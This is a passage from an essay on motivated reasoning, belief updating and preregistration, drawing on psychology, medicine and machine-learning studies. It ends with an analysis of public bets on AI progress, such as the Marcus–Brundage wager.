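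Michael Mahoney tried something similar on scientists in 1977. He sent 75 reviewers for a behavioural psychology journal a manuscript about whether rewards spoil children's interest in an activity. Behavioural psychology relies heavily on rewarding people for good behaviour. Every copy described the same methods, but Mahoney varied the results. Reviewers who received results favourable to rewards rated the methods 4.2 out of 6 on average, while those who received the opposite results rated them 2.4. Mahoney had also accidentally made a small mistake in the manuscript. About seven in ten of the reviewers with unwelcome results spotted it, compared with a quarter of those with welcome ones. These figures are rough because each version had only about 15 reviewers.

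In 1993 Jonathan Koehler asked parapsychologists and organized sceptics to judge invented studies of extrasensory perception. Both groups thought a study was better when its results agreed with their own view. The difference was larger for overall verdicts, such as the quality of the methods, than for specific points, such as whether the experimenters had randomized properly. Judgements on specific points are presumably harder to distort because other people can check them.

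Memory can then remove any remaining discomfort. Before Richard Nixon visited Peking and Moscow in 1972, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked Israeli students how likely various outcomes were, for example that Nixon would meet Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the visits, they asked the students to recall the figures they had given. About three-quarters remembered giving higher probabilities than they had for things they believed had happened, and the distortion was greater after longer gaps. Psychologists call this *hindsight bias*. The students had no stake in Nixon's travels, so the bias does not require a motive. It still protects a view, because someone who remembers half expecting a result sees no reason to revise the view.

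### Political experts who turned out wrong

The psychologist Philip Tetlock became interested in forecasting in the 1980s, when he saw political advisers on the left and right explain away their mistakes about the Soviet Union. Liberals had been sure that Ronald Reagan was a dangerous idiot, and conservatives had been sure that the Soviet system was permanent. In a talk, *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs*, Tetlock (2007) called this kind of reasoning an "outcome-irrelevant learning structure", in which people draw the same lesson whatever happens.

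From the mid-1980s until 2003, Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. For some questions, he also in effect asked them to state in numbers how much an outcome would change their minds. Experts said how confident they were in their own account of the forces at work, how likely each outcome was if that account was right, and how likely it was if the best rival account was right. The last two figures give a likelihood ratio, so Tetlock could calculate how much each expert had implicitly promised to change their confidence. He went back to them after the outcome was known.

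Suppose an expert is 80% confident in her own account, and an outcome occurs that she had given a 15% chance if she was right and a 60% chance if her rival was. Her odds of being right should fall from 4:1 to 1:1, so her confidence should drop to 50%. Tetlock called experts who draw on many ideas foxes, and those who explain most things with one big idea hedgehogs. According to *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, a review of his 2005 book, foxes moved about 59% as far as they should have when a result surprised them, and hedgehogs moved 19%. In this example, a typical fox would end up at 62% and a typical hedgehog at 74%. In some of the exercises, hedgehogs became more confident after being wrong. These averages don't show how many experts conceded outright.

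The experts were rarely short of reasons. Tetlock sorted these into what he called belief system defences, including the following:

- **I was almost right.** Experts who had predicted that Canada would break up could point to Quebec's 1995 referendum, in which 49.4% voted for sovereignty. Those who had expected the Soviet Communist Party to stay in power could argue that the 1991 coup would have succeeded with more competent plotters.
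- **I was wrong only about the timing.** Quebec will still leave, but later.
- **Something from outside interfered.** The theory was sound, and an event that it had never claimed to cover, such as a leader's sudden death, upset the forecast.
- **The question was unimportant.** It never touched the core of the theory, or forecasting is a poor test of understanding in the first place.
- **It was the right mistake to make.** Overestimating the Soviet threat was safer than underestimating it.

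Each of these is sometimes true. The referendum was close, and the astronomers who kept Newton's laws when Uranus departed from its predicted orbit were right to suspect an outside influence. But Tetlock found that experts whose forecasts had failed favored the idea that history had nearly gone the other way, while those whose forecasts had succeeded seldom thought they had nearly been wrong. This difference is suspicious, because if close calls are common in politics, about as many successes as failures should have been close. Tetlock also rescored the forecasts, giving partial credit for being nearly right or early. This narrowed the gap between hedgehogs and foxes, but closed it only when he was very generous to the hedgehogs.

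Experts also remembered giving higher probabilities to what had happened than Tetlock had recorded. Some may have felt no need for a defence because they did not remember being wrong.

### How far psychologists moved

Tetlock's experts had public reputations tied to large theories. A more recent study, *Psychologists Substantially (But Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence* (McDiarmid, 2021), tested scientists on ordinary findings in their own discipline and recorded what they had promised beforehand. Many well-known results in psychology have failed when other laboratories repeated the experiments, and the study took its new evidence from several large replication projects under way in the late 2010s.

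Psychologists, from graduate students upwards, read summaries of up to three published findings that other teams were about to retest. One finding was that Americans were more likely than people in Hong Kong to place a rich person's home in the north of an imaginary city. The psychologists estimated the probability that each effect was real, meaning larger than a trivial size. Some also read the plan for the replication and predicted what they would believe after each of six possible results. Twelve to eighteen months later, the psychologists read the actual result and gave a new probability, without a reminder of their old one. The analysis covers 1,096 people. McDiarmid compared their answers with a Bayesian model, which combined each person's starting belief with the replication data. The table gives the average probability that the effect was real.

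| The replication should have | Before | What they predicted they would say | What they said | Bayesian model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowered their belief | 63% | 31% | 28% | 5% |
| Raised their belief | 68% | 70% | 80% | 97% |

The psychologists changed their views at least as much as they had predicted, and considerably more when new evidence supported a finding. UC Merced, where one co-author of the later journal article works, describes the predictions simply as accurate in its summary of the article (2021). On either account, these scientists changed their views when their stated conditions were met, unlike Tetlock's hedgehogs.

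But the updates they had promised were too small by the model's standard. The promised updates covered about 60% of the distance to the model's figure when belief should have fallen, and about 40% when it should have risen. The shortfall looks worse in odds. If one person had held the average opinions, a fall from 63% to 28% would imply a likelihood ratio of about 4 against the effect, whereas a fall to the model's 5% would imply about 30. So a person can update as much as they promised and still underrate the evidence, if the promise underrated it too.

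The model may prescribe too large an update. It assumes that a replication tests exactly the same effect as the original study, but psychologists often suspect that a change of setting or population matters. McDiarmid checked this by looking only at cases in which people gave the replication the top quality rating and saw only minor differences from the original. They still moved only to 17% where the model prescribed 4%, and to 83% where it prescribed 98%. The model also assumes that beliefs about the size of an effect follow a bell curve. The psychologists' updates would be correct only if those curves were about 2.75 times narrower than the ones McDiarmid derived from their answers, meaning they had been much surer of their estimates than they said.

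Motivated reasoning does not seem to explain much of the shortfall. People who had seen the plan rated the replication's quality before and after they knew the result, so McDiarmid could test whether believers in a finding rated a replication lower once it had failed. McDiarmid found only a faint sign of this, and it disappeared in other versions of the analysis. People with a personal stake in a finding changed their views more than others when it failed to replicate, mainly because they had started with more confidence in it. Among people who started out equally confident, those with a stake changed theirs slightly less. People who considered themselves experts on bias did no better than anyone else, while those who scored higher on a questionnaire about intellectual humility updated a little more.

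Most of the participants were judging other people's work, in confidence, for a gift card. Many could also have guessed that the study was about changing one's mind and may have tried to look open-minded. An AI researcher who has defended a thesis in public for ten years is more like Tetlock's experts.

Scientists who update cautiously may also be having trouble with statistics rather than trying to protect a view. Van den Akker, Wicherts and colleagues (2023), in *How do psychology researchers interpret the results of multiple replication studies?*, showed researchers the results of four imaginary experiments that tested one theory. Only about 2% combined the results as Bayes' rule requires. Their 2025 correction reverses a word in the abstract, which now reads that many researchers *underestimate* the evidence for a theory when some of the experiments succeed. This mistake is easy to make.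 Suppose each experiment has a 50% chance of a positive result if the theory is true and a 5% chance if it is false. Two successes out of four look inconclusive, but they are about 28 times more probable if the theory is true.

### Whether contrary evidence backfires

Some studies have claimed that unwelcome evidence makes people hold their views more firmly. If that were common, there would be little point in asking experts what would change their minds. The 1979 experiment seemed to show this, and in 2010 Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported a *backfire effect*, in which some readers of a news article believed a false claim about Iraqi weapons more strongly after seeing a correction.

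The 1979 result rests on students' own estimates of how much they had changed, and people are poor judges of that. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) ran four studies and again found polarization in the changes people reported. But according to the online appendix on backlash, no replication that measured opinions before and after has found it. Kuhn and Lao's *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996) concluded that moderate people sometimes become more extreme after reading mixed evidence, but not often.

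The other weakness is the lack of a comparison group. All 48 students read one study on each side, so the experiment could not show how their opinions would have moved with different evidence or none. The political scientists Guess and Coppock (2018) added comparison groups in three experiments. In the one on capital punishment, they gave nearly 700 people two studies each, in randomly chosen combinations: both in favour of deterrence, both against, one of each, or at least one with no clear result. The 118 people who saw one of each closely repeated the old pattern, with each camp preferring its own study and claiming to have become more extreme. But comparisons between the randomly chosen groups showed that both camps had moved in the direction of the evidence they read. People who read two favourable studies ended up about one point higher on a seven-point scale of belief in deterrence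 than people who read two unfavourable ones, and the difference was almost the same for supporters and opponents.

Their other experiments concerned the minimum wage and gun control. Of 24 estimated effects, 23 were in the direction of the evidence, although fewer than half were statistically clear. The gun control experiment took place within weeks of a mass shooting in Orlando, when backlash should have been especially likely. Evidence that gun laws do harm hardly changed people's views on specific policies, but it slightly reduced general support for stricter laws, most clearly among people who had favoured them. Guess and Coppock acknowledge that averages can hide individuals who move against the evidence. They also cite Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter, who tried 36 corrections in the style of Nyhan and Reifler's and found that one backfired.

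Only the 1979 experiment's finding of uneven scrutiny has held up. People rate a study more harshly when they dislike its conclusion, but the study still tends to move their views toward that conclusion.

### When distrust is reasonable

Even the uneven scrutiny may not be bias. Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand argued in 2020 that the usual experiments cannot separate what people want to be true from what they already believe. A report that contradicts a well-founded belief is more likely to be mistaken than one that agrees with it, so an impartial reader should trust it less. Most people would doubt a thermometer that showed 50°C in their kitchen, whatever temperature they hoped for.

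The effect can be large. Imagine a reader who is 95% sure of a claim. She reads a report from a source that she thinks is equally likely to be good (right 90% of the time) or worthless (right half the time). If the report supports the claim, her confidence that the source is good should rise from 50% to 63%. If it contradicts the claim, her confidence should fall to 22%. A reader who is 95% sure that the claim is false should do the reverse. Neither reader has any preference about the answer, but their judgments would show the same pattern as those of Lord's students.

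Koehler did a similar analysis of his own data and concluded that the scientists' behaviour might be defensible. The argument is also relevant to the finding, by Dan Kahan and others, that people who are good with numbers can be more divided over politically charged data than people who are not. This looks like people using their skill to defend what they want to believe, but it could also mean that they have more settled beliefs about the facts and check new claims against them.

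However, the argument does not justify ignoring the evidence. In the example, the reader who is 95% sure should fall to 89% after a contrary report, even though she now thinks the source is probably worthless. Four such reports from separate sources should lower her confidence to 39%, and as it falls, she should also start to trust the earlier reports more. Lord and his colleagues made a related point in 1979. They accepted that students could trust a study less because it conflicted with what they knew, but objected that the students then counted the mixed evidence as further support for the belief they had used to judge it.

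### When a leading scientist dies

Fields can change faster or slower than the people in them. Max Planck remarked that a new scientific truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up with it. Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin tested a version of this claim in 2019. They compared the narrow fields of 452 eminent life scientists who had died while still active in research with similar fields whose leading figures were still alive.

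After a star died, former collaborators published about 20% fewer papers in the field, while outsiders who had never worked with the star published about 8% more. The outsiders drew on different earlier research, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Few of the stars were editing journals or sitting on funding committees when they died, so they probably hadn't been blocking rivals directly. Azoulay and his colleagues think outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a dominant figure. Fewer outsiders entered fields where the star's collaborators still held such positions.

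This supports Planck only in part. The study counted papers and did not measure beliefs, so the stars might have been willing to change their minds if anyone had put the case to them. It also doesn't show that their ideas were wrong, since a field can benefit from attention to neglected questions too. Direct evidence on age and belief is less favourable to Planck. In a 1978 study of British scientists' reactions to Darwin, David Hull and colleagues found that age explained less than a tenth of the variation in whether the scientists had accepted evolution ten years after *On the Origin of Species*.

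### Telling bias from caution in a single case

Mahoney could show that his reviewers were biased as a group, but not that any particular reviewer was. A reviewer who gave the methods a low mark might have given the same mark if the results had been different. The same problem arises when a well-known researcher dismisses a result in AI, because nobody can check how that researcher would have responded to the opposite result.

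An objection made before the outcome was known cannot be a reaction to it, which is why McDiarmid asked for ratings both before and after. The same reasoning applied to the AI critics whose qualifications were already on record. Later objections are harder to assess, because some flaws become visible only when an odd result makes people look. One can then check whether the objector has accepted other studies with the same flaw. For example, someone who rejects a benchmark because it has only 50 questions should also have rejected it when the machines were failing.

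A sincere excuse usually has consequences that others can check. If leaked answers explain a model's high score, the model should score lower on new questions. If a forecast was wrong only about timing, its author should be able to give a new date, and should lose more confidence if that date also passes without the event. If an outside shock caused the error, the forecast should do better in similar cases without one. An excuse with no such consequences may still be true, but its author has given others no reason to believe it.

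The size of the reaction also matters. The cautious reader in the earlier example moved by six points after one doubtful report, which an observer would hardly have noticed. A biased reader might not have moved at all. Without figures from before and after, an observer can tell the two readers apart only as contrary reports accumulate. By the fourth report, the cautious reader has changed sides, while the biased one has found a separate fault in each. Much of the argument for fixing tests in advance is that people could find out sooner which kind of reader they are dealing with.

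## Preregistration and other ways of fixing the test before the result

Psychologists can test whether committing to a standard changes people's judgement by having some people choose the standard before they see the evidence and others afterwards. In the best-known experiment of this kind, in 2005, Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen asked students to assess applicants for police chief, some streetwise and others well educated. The students saw the same strengths in the men and the women, but tended to decide that the job required whichever strength the man had. In a further experiment, the discrimination disappeared among students who rated the importance of each qualification before they learned the applicant's sex.

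The evidence for this well-known finding is fairly thin. The samples were small. In *Creative destruction in science* (2020), Tierney, Hardy and colleagues used many more people to repeat the experiment that had shown the bias, and male evaluators favoured the women. The researchers suspected that people who take part in many studies have learned what such experiments test. They did not repeat the experiment on commitment, but if evaluators no longer discriminate against women in this task, nobody can use it to check whether commitment prevents discrimination.

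Other experiments have had results similar to the original. Axt and To (2024), in *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, describe a contest that tested 30 ways to reduce favouritism towards attractive applicants in a mock admissions task. Getting people to commit to criteria was among the most effective, though practice with immediate feedback did best. *Interventions to Reduce Implicit Bias in High-Stakes Professional Judgements*, a 2025 review, found that seven of eight interventions that added structure to decisions worked. Several of these also changed the criteria, for example by giving teachers a detailed marking scheme, so they don't isolate the effect of choosing criteria early. Axt and To found very few recent studies of commitment in this area, and they warn that people can commit to a bad standard. A lender who promises to judge everyone by payment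 history will treat applicants consistently, but may still disadvantage Black applicants, whose credit scores partly reflect past discrimination.

### Committing to a view of the evidence

In *Pre-commitment and Updating Beliefs*, Charles Ebersole (2019) had people read about two studies comparing home care with day care for children. One study assigned children to the two kinds of care at random, and the other matched similar children statistically. Some participants had to say which method was more valid before they learned what either study had found. The other participants rated a study's method lower when its result contradicted their beliefs about childcare. Those who had committed in advance didn't show this pattern, and they also changed their beliefs more. Celniker (2022), in *Blinding Evaluations of Scientific Evidence Reveals and Reduces Partisan Biases*, reports a similar benefit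 when partisans judge a study's methods without knowing its results.

A surprising result can be a good reason to trust a study less, so removing the link is not obviously an improvement. But Ebersole's participants had committed to a view about two general methods, and one unexpected finding about day care is very weak evidence about whether random assignment is better than matching. Tierney and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that participants' beliefs about childcare affected their ratings, but their hopes did not. So commitment seems to have restrained the influence of prior beliefs here, which are not necessarily wishful thinking.

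Ebersole also ran several experiments using a difficult anagram task. Some people predicted their score before the task, and others reported afterwards what they would have predicted. The early predictions were further from the actual scores, so the people who made them had a larger gap to account for, and they revised their opinion of their own verbal ability more. Faulty memory of their earlier self-ratings did not seem to explain the larger revision.

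People who state what would change their minds must say what they will believe later, which goes beyond making a prediction or giving a view about methods. *Are Preconceptions Postconceptions?* (Lilley and Wheaton, 2024) tested this with 2,000 Americans on nine political issues. On climate change, for instance, people guessed how many of the past 20 years NASA counted among the hottest on record. One group then learned the true figure, 19, and gave their opinions. Another group said what their opinions would be if the figure were 19, and did the same for two other figures. A third group gave their opinions without any figure.

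The people who imagined the facts said they would change their minds, but those who actually received the facts gave much the same answers as those who received nothing. The gap was widest when a fact was awkward for the person's own political side, which suggests motivated reasoning. Part of the gap may instead arise because people who consider three different figures in turn feel they ought to give three different answers.

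A different experiment suggests that people don't always overreact to imagined evidence. In *Contingent Belief Updating*, Aina, Amelio and Brütt (2023) start from the Bayesian rule that the belief people say they would hold after seeing some evidence should match the belief they hold once they see it. Their 2024 version reports that people depart from this rule partly because imagined evidence seems less informative to them than real evidence. That error would make people predict too small a change in their beliefs, whereas Lilley and Wheaton's participants predicted too large a change.

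At the end of the survey, Lilley and Wheaton told the second group the true figures as well. Each issue had two questions, and each person had said in advance how they would answer just one. On that question, people mostly answered as they had said they would. On the other, their views changed almost as little as those of people who had promised nothing, even though the questions were closely related. For example, one was whether climate change is happening and the other was whether the government should act strongly against it. The promise still had an effect a week later, but it was weaker.

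People may have been trying to stay consistent with an answer they remembered, without changing their wider view. If AI researchers behave the same way, someone who promises to expect AGI sooner after a certain result has not committed to worrying about it more. Christiano's promise is better here because he gave separate figures for transformative AI and for a hard takeoff. But the psychologists in McDiarmid's study moved at least as far as they had predicted, so a gap between promise and behaviour is not inevitable, though their questions were much less political.

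### How preregistration works

Scientists have turned advance commitment into a routine called *preregistration*, in which they publish their hypotheses and plan of analysis before they see the data. *Ten simple rules for designing and conducting undergraduate replication projects* lists the usual contents as the research question, hypotheses, design, measures and analysis plan. In practice, researchers do the following:

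1. They state what they expect to find, who or what they will study, and which measurement will decide the matter.
2. They choose the statistical test, and write rules for when to stop collecting data and which data to leave out.
3. They file the plan with a public registry, such as the Open Science Framework, which records the date.
4. They collect the data, run the planned analysis and report it. They can analyse the data in other ways too, but they label those analyses as exploratory.

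These rules are needed because researchers can analyse their data in many reasonable ways, and some of those ways may produce a positive result by chance. By convention, a result is statistically significant if one at least as striking would occur less than 5% of the time when there is no real effect. A researcher who tests a treatment that does nothing on 20 unrelated measures has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of at least one significant result. In 2011 Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn simulated four common practices, such as adding participants after a first look at the data, and found that together they raised the false-positive rate from 5% to about 61%. They also used such practices on real data to get a significant result for an impossible claim, that listening to the Beatles' *When I'm Sixty-Four* makes people younger.

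Life scientists often omit experiments that "did not work". Some failures are genuine, such as a contaminated sample, but a researcher who already knows the result may look for contamination only when the result is disappointing. *Addressing selective reporting of experiments through predefined exclusion criteria* (Neves and Amaral, 2020) suggests deciding beforehand what would count as not working.

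People who repeat other scientists' experiments face an especially awkward version of this problem, which the sociologist Harry Collins called the *experimenters' regress*. They need to know the right result to judge whether an experiment was done properly, but they can only learn the right result from a properly done experiment. *Replication After Collins* (2025), based on fieldwork among replication researchers, describes how they get round this by writing down beforehand what will count as a successful replication. They may also ask the original authors to approve the plan. One researcher explained that otherwise people would always "interpret it in their own way". The plan makes it harder for either side to start calling the experiment fatally flawed after the result goes against them, though it doesn't prove that the experiment was competent.

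A *Registered Report* goes further by committing the journal as well. The journal *Cortex* introduced the format in 2013, and hundreds of others have since adopted it. Researchers submit their introduction, methods and analysis plan before collecting data, so reviewers can ask for changes in time. If the editors are satisfied, they promise to publish the study whatever the result, as long as the researchers follow the plan and draw reasonable conclusions. After the study, reviewers check that they did, but cannot reject the paper because the result is dull or because they dislike it.

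### Fewer positive results

Medicine provides a before-and-after comparison. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by one US institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published later, 2 (8%) did. The US government opened its public registry of trials in 2000, and leading medical journals made registration a condition of publication in 2005.

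A lot else changed in those years. Standard care for heart disease improved, which left new treatments less to add, and researchers may have tested the most promising ideas first. The 57% may also have been unusually high. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* (2024) found that only 33 of 120 very large trials, from many areas of medicine, significantly favoured the treatment on the main outcome. Registration is still a plausible part of the explanation, because Kaplan and Irvin also found that in 12 of the 25 later trials, the treatment significantly improved some cardiovascular measure other than the main one. If the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome afterwards, they could have reported many of those trials as successes.

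In 2021, Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers from the field. The first hypothesis in each paper was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports. The 96% figure is implausibly high, whatever explains the 44%. Psychologists often aim for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, and many studies fall short of that. With an 80% chance, a field would get positive results only 80% of the time even if all its hypotheses were true.

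The format may not have caused the whole 52-point difference. Scientists may choose a Registered Report when they doubt an effect, because they know they can publish even if they don't find it. More than half of the Registered Reports were replications, often of findings that people already distrusted. But new hypotheses were supported only a little more often, at 50%. A fairer test would assign studies to the two formats at random, which would be difficult because the format could affect researchers' careers.

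Preregistration seems to do much less without the journal's promise to publish whatever the result. In 2024 Olmo van den Akker and colleagues compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar studies that were not preregistered. The preregistered studies had larger samples, but their share of positive results was no lower. This may be because journals still preferred positive results, so preregistered studies with negative results went unpublished. Researchers may also have preregistered the studies they were most confident in. Still, the contrast with Registered Reports suggests that a scientist's commitment works better when someone else reviews it and makes a commitment in return.

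Researchers who have tried preregistration mostly like it. *A survey on how preregistration affects the research workflow* (Sarafoglou, Kovacs and colleagues, 2022) covered 355 researchers, 299 of whom had preregistered a study. Respondents generally thought that preregistration improved their projects but made more work. People who dislike the practice are probably less likely to try it or to answer a survey about it. The push for preregistration is still spreading, and *A call for preregistration of in vitro research* (April 2026) recommends it for laboratory work on cells.

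### Loose plans and undisclosed changes

A public plan restrains researchers only if someone reads it. In 2021 Aline Claesen and colleagues took 27 studies that had earned a preregistration badge from the journal *Psychological Science* and compared each with its plan. Only two had followed the plan completely, and just one of the others disclosed every change. Medicine, with its much older rules, had similar problems. Ben Goldacre's team checked 67 trials as leading medical journals published them and found that 58 had dropped planned outcomes or added new ones without saying so.

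Changing a plan can be sensible, for example when a machine breaks, too few patients enrol, or the chosen statistical test turns out to be wrong for the data. Readers who know about such changes can allow for them and check whether the planned analysis would have given the same answer.

Some plans are too vague to constrain researchers, such as a promise to "examine the relationship" between two things. Abel Brodeur and colleagues studied this in economics, using nearly 16,000 test results from randomized trials in leading journals. They found clear signs of less selective reporting in trials with a detailed analysis plan, but not in trials with only a registration. Saying that a certain AI result would "shift my view" differs from naming a probability in the same way, but economists have been able to measure the effect of the added detail.

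Even a detailed plan may not reveal a bad theory. In 2020 Aba Szollosi and colleagues argued that preregistration treats a symptom of a deeper problem in psychology, which is that its theories are so loose that they predict almost anything. Writing a prediction down in advance does not make its success good evidence for a theory that didn't require that prediction. If the theory did require it, the date of the prediction shouldn't matter. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit shifted by 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicted, but this still strongly supported Einstein's theory of gravity, because his theory gave that figure with nothing to adjust.

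The same conclusion about Mercury follows from Bayes' rule, which takes no account of when anyone did the calculation. But most theories about the mind, or about the future of AI, don't give exact probabilities for the evidence, so people have to supply them by judgement, which hindsight distorts. Defenders of preregistration, such as Lakens, reply that it is meant to let other people see how severely a researcher tested a claim, not to improve theories. The severity of a test is how likely it was to expose the claim as false if it was false. Writing the plan can also show researchers that they don't know what their theory predicts. This defence seems right to me as an account of testing, but a field could preregister everything and still spend years on ideas that were never worth testing.

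### Forecasting other people's results

Researchers can also commit themselves to predictions about studies they have no part in. In 2019 the economists Stefano DellaVigna, Devin Pope and Eva Vivalt proposed collecting forecasts of a study's results before anyone knows them, and they later opened the Social Science Prediction Platform to do this. A research team posts a short description of its experiment, and other people predict the outcome before a closing date. Aina and colleagues, for example, posted their experiment on imagined evidence with a five-minute survey that closed on 17 March 2023.

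The forecasts make it harder for people to claim afterwards that a result was obvious. They can also make a finding of no effect interesting, if most experts had expected a large effect. And they show who predicts well. In an earlier experiment, DellaVigna and Pope asked 208 academics how hard people would work at a dull typing task under 15 different incentives. The average forecast was more accurate than 96% of the individual ones, and academics with higher rank or more citations did no better than the rest.

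Forecasts are less reliable on complicated questions. Tierney and colleagues asked independent scientists to predict 24 effects in their hiring study. The average forecasts had a correlation of only 0.19 with the results, which could easily be chance with so few effects. The forecasters were notably wrong about how male evaluators would choose.

METR's trial, in which AI tools made programmers 19% slower, is a good example from AI. Before it began, economists predicted that the tools would cut the time needed by 39%, machine learning experts predicted 38%, and the programmers themselves expected 24%. Because these forecasts were recorded, nobody could claim afterwards that the experts had predicted a slowdown. But the forecasters had not said what a slowdown would mean for their wider views, so they could still blame the unusual setting, in which experienced people worked on large projects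 they already knew well. To make a forecast a stated condition for changing their minds, they would also have to say how likely the result was if their general view of AI was wrong, as Tetlock asked his political experts to do.

### Preregistration in machine learning

Machine learning has had a partial substitute for preregistration for decades. Researchers train a system on one set of examples and test it on another they kept aside. If they fix the test set and the scoring before building the system, they cannot easily choose a flattering test later. But they can still choose which systems to report. In 2025 Shivalika Singh and colleagues found that Meta had tested 27 private versions of its models on Chatbot Arena, a popular public ranking, before releasing Llama 4. The best of 27 scores will look good partly by luck, even if the versions are equally capable.

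Researchers comparing new methods with older ones can similarly choose how much effort to put into adjusting each method's settings. In 2018 Gábor Melis and colleagues adjusted the settings of an older kind of language model more carefully than usual, and it beat several newer designs that had supposedly replaced it. A preregistered comparison could specify how much effort each method will get.

Workshops at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, tried something close to Registered Reports in 2020 and 2021. Reviewers judged proposals that had no results yet, and researchers ran the experiments after their proposals were accepted. The format has remained rare. Engineers often learn what works by trying things quickly, and few want to wait months for reviewers before starting. No one appears to have compared the share of positive results in the workshop papers with the share in ordinary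 papers, as Scheel and her colleagues did in psychology.

Tests for large language models are harder to protect because the questions may be in the training data. In 2024 a team at Scale AI wrote new school mathematics problems to match those of a popular benchmark. Some models scored noticeably lower on the new problems, while the leading ones hardly dropped. So leakage can inflate scores, but it does not explain every high one. Researchers can keep questions secret, but they have to send them to a company's computers to test its model. Questions that nobody has written yet, such as those of the next mathematical olympiad, are safer.

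The system can also change while researchers are studying it. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognizing prime numbers had fallen from 98% in March to 2% in June. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that every number in the test was prime. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime", so neither had shown that it could tell primes from non-primes. Registering the test in advance would not have improved it, although a reviewer might have noticed that the plan included no non-primes.

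The people being studied change along with the AI systems. When METR tried to repeat its experiment with newer tools, some programmers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. Those were probably the tasks where AI helped most, which is one reason METR thought its new estimate was too low. Within about a year, the original design had become difficult to carry out.

Researchers can name an exact model version in their plan, but the company may withdraw it before they finish. Models with downloadable weights do not have this problem, though they are usually not the strongest available. Researchers can also write a substitution rule, such as using whichever public model leads a named ranking on the day testing begins. Christiano's rule for choosing the hardest olympiad problem worked the same way.

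## Public bets on AI progress

A researcher whose preregistered prediction fails may be embarrassed, but someone who has bet on a prediction also loses money. The two sides of a bet have to agree beforehand on the odds, a deadline and how to judge the result. People who state on their own what would change their minds often leave these details out.

In August 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen bet the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho that AI would soon cause explosive growth in the United States. The terms, set out in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), are unusually careful. MacAskill's side wins if real output per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15% above its highest level up to a year earlier. Using the earlier peak means that a rebound from a recession can't decide the bet. If output fell from 100 to 85 and then recovered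 to 98, it would have grown by 15% without AI contributing. The five also named the official data series and agreed to count only humans as people, even if statisticians someday include AI systems in the population. If growth comes out between 14.5% and 15.5%, they will wait for the third official estimate. They will choose a judge only if there is a dispute, when agreeing on one may be harder.

MacAskill's side risks $60,000 to win $240,000. Anyone who risks an amount S to win an amount W breaks even on average if their chance of winning is

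S / (S + W)

which here is 60/300, or 20%. MacAskill's side should therefore think that explosive growth has more than a 20% chance, and Moll's side that it has less. Neither has to say how much more or less. Christiano revealed more about his views by publishing his 8% for the olympiad than he would have by accepting a bet at some agreed odds.

### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI, made a bet with much more lopsided odds in December 2024. If AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. If not, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses.

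- Brundage breaks even if he is 91% sure of winning (20,000/22,000).
- Marcus breaks even if he is 9% sure of winning (2,000/22,000).

The terms suggest Brundage was very confident, but Marcus could have accepted them even if he had expected to lose. The two later added a note asking readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds. The 54 forecasters who answered Metaculus's question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* in January 2025 gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. If they were right, Brundage would lose about $16,300 on average.

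Even the 91% is only a rough guide to what Brundage believed. Both men pledged to donate their full amounts whoever wins, so the loser gives up only the choice of charity. The break-even points stay the same, but losing matters much less, so Brundage may have accepted poor odds to get a public test.

The eight-out-of-ten threshold is also stricter than it sounds, because three of the tasks call for prize-winning work. Even if Brundage was certain that AI would do the other seven, he still needed a 91% chance that it would do at least one of those three. That requires about a 55% chance for each if the three are independent, and more if they tend to succeed or fail together.

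Nobody seems to have tested most of the tasks on the bet's terms, so the middle column below is an estimate based on what AI systems have done elsewhere.

| Task | Done by late 2026? | Room for dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and summarize it without spoilers or inventions | Probably feasible | How many mistakes a judge would forgive |
| Read new novels and reliably answer questions about what they imply | Probably feasible | "Reliably" |
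| Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without obvious inventions | Probably feasible | An amendment asks for the quality of *New York Times* obituaries |
| Learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it | Partly: by Cotra's count, AI plays Pokémon like a ten-year-old | "Almost any" |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Probably feasible if a program checks each citation | Whom the brief has to persuade |
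| Reliably write bug-free programs of over 10,000 lines for a non-expert | Long programs, yes; bug-free ones, unproven | Testing can find bugs but seldom rule them out |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre fiction and non-fiction | No clear example | Taste |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | No clear example | Taste |
| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries | Disputed | Whether mathematics counts, and how much human help is too much |
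| Convert proofs from the mathematical literature into checkable form | Almost certainly feasible | Which 20 papers, and how much background reading they may require |

If this is right, the last task is nearly secure and six others are within reach, which would leave Brundage one short of the eight he needs. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis could be the eighth. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks the proof removes the suspicion that AI was only solving famous problems that happened to suit machines. But Marcus has already pointed to Alpöge's guidance, and he could add that "paradigm-shifting" suggests a discovery that changes which questions people ask, while the proof answers one that mathematicians had been asking since 1859.

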